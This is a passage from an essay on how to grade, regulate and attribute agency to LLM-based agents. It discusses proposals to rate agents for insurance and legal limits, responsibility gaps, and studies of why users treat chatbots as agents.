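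*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead proposes rating systems by how rigid their preferences are, how independently they operate and how long they keep to a goal. It suggests measuring and controlling these properties through the model's internal representations, then using the results to set insurance prices and legal limits. This approach comes closer to testing whether a system has goals, but the evidence so far suggests that this is hard to measure reliably.

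Grades do not determine who should be held responsible for a harm. If a car graded 4 for autonomy injures someone after its operator switched off the required monitoring, the grade helps to show that the operator was negligent. But if everyone followed the rules, the responsibility gap remains. Grades also do not measure moral status, and they can go out of date when a developer adds memory or a new tool. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open when such a change turns one agent into another, which matters if the earlier system had a licence or owed somebody compensation.

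### When people see an agent

Whether people treat a machine as an agent is a separate question, and psychologists and sociologists can investigate it without a theory of agency. De Santis and Rizzi (2025), in *Noosemia*, propose that users attribute intentions and an inner life to a chatbot because it speaks fluently and surprises them, while they can't see how it produces its answers. They have not tested this theory. In an experiment by Fabian Anicker and Golo Flaßhoff, some people described a chatbot as an agent after talking with it, and others did not.

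Timaite and Castelle (2025), who report that experiment in *Agents without Agency*, conclude that agency is something people confer on one another and on machines, not a property of a system. In their view, treating someone as answerable is an important part of conferring it. All six definitions of agents they examined from 1990s AI research included control over behaviour, but only one included any form of accountability, which was an obligation to return favours. They criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for adopting such definitions uncritically.

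Timaite and Castelle are right that accountability depends on relations between people. Measuring a network's weights could not reveal who has to compensate a victim. But they go too far in calling talk of increasing agency nonsensical. Researchers can measure how long a system works without help or test whether it finds a new route when the old one fails, and the results don't depend on whether anybody regards the system as an agent.

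People's reports about a machine are therefore primarily evidence about people. If two users disagree about the same chatbot, they may have had different expectations or different conversations with it. Their attributions become evidence about the machine when they lead to successful predictions, as Dennett requires, and a questionnaire about impressions doesn't test that. Timaite and Castelle point out that companies have a reason to encourage such impressions, since a public that sees an AI system as the agent may blame it instead of its maker. If a carmaker's advertising persuaded people that its cars make their own decisions, and they then blamed the car for a crash in a survey, their answers would show how well the advertising had worked.
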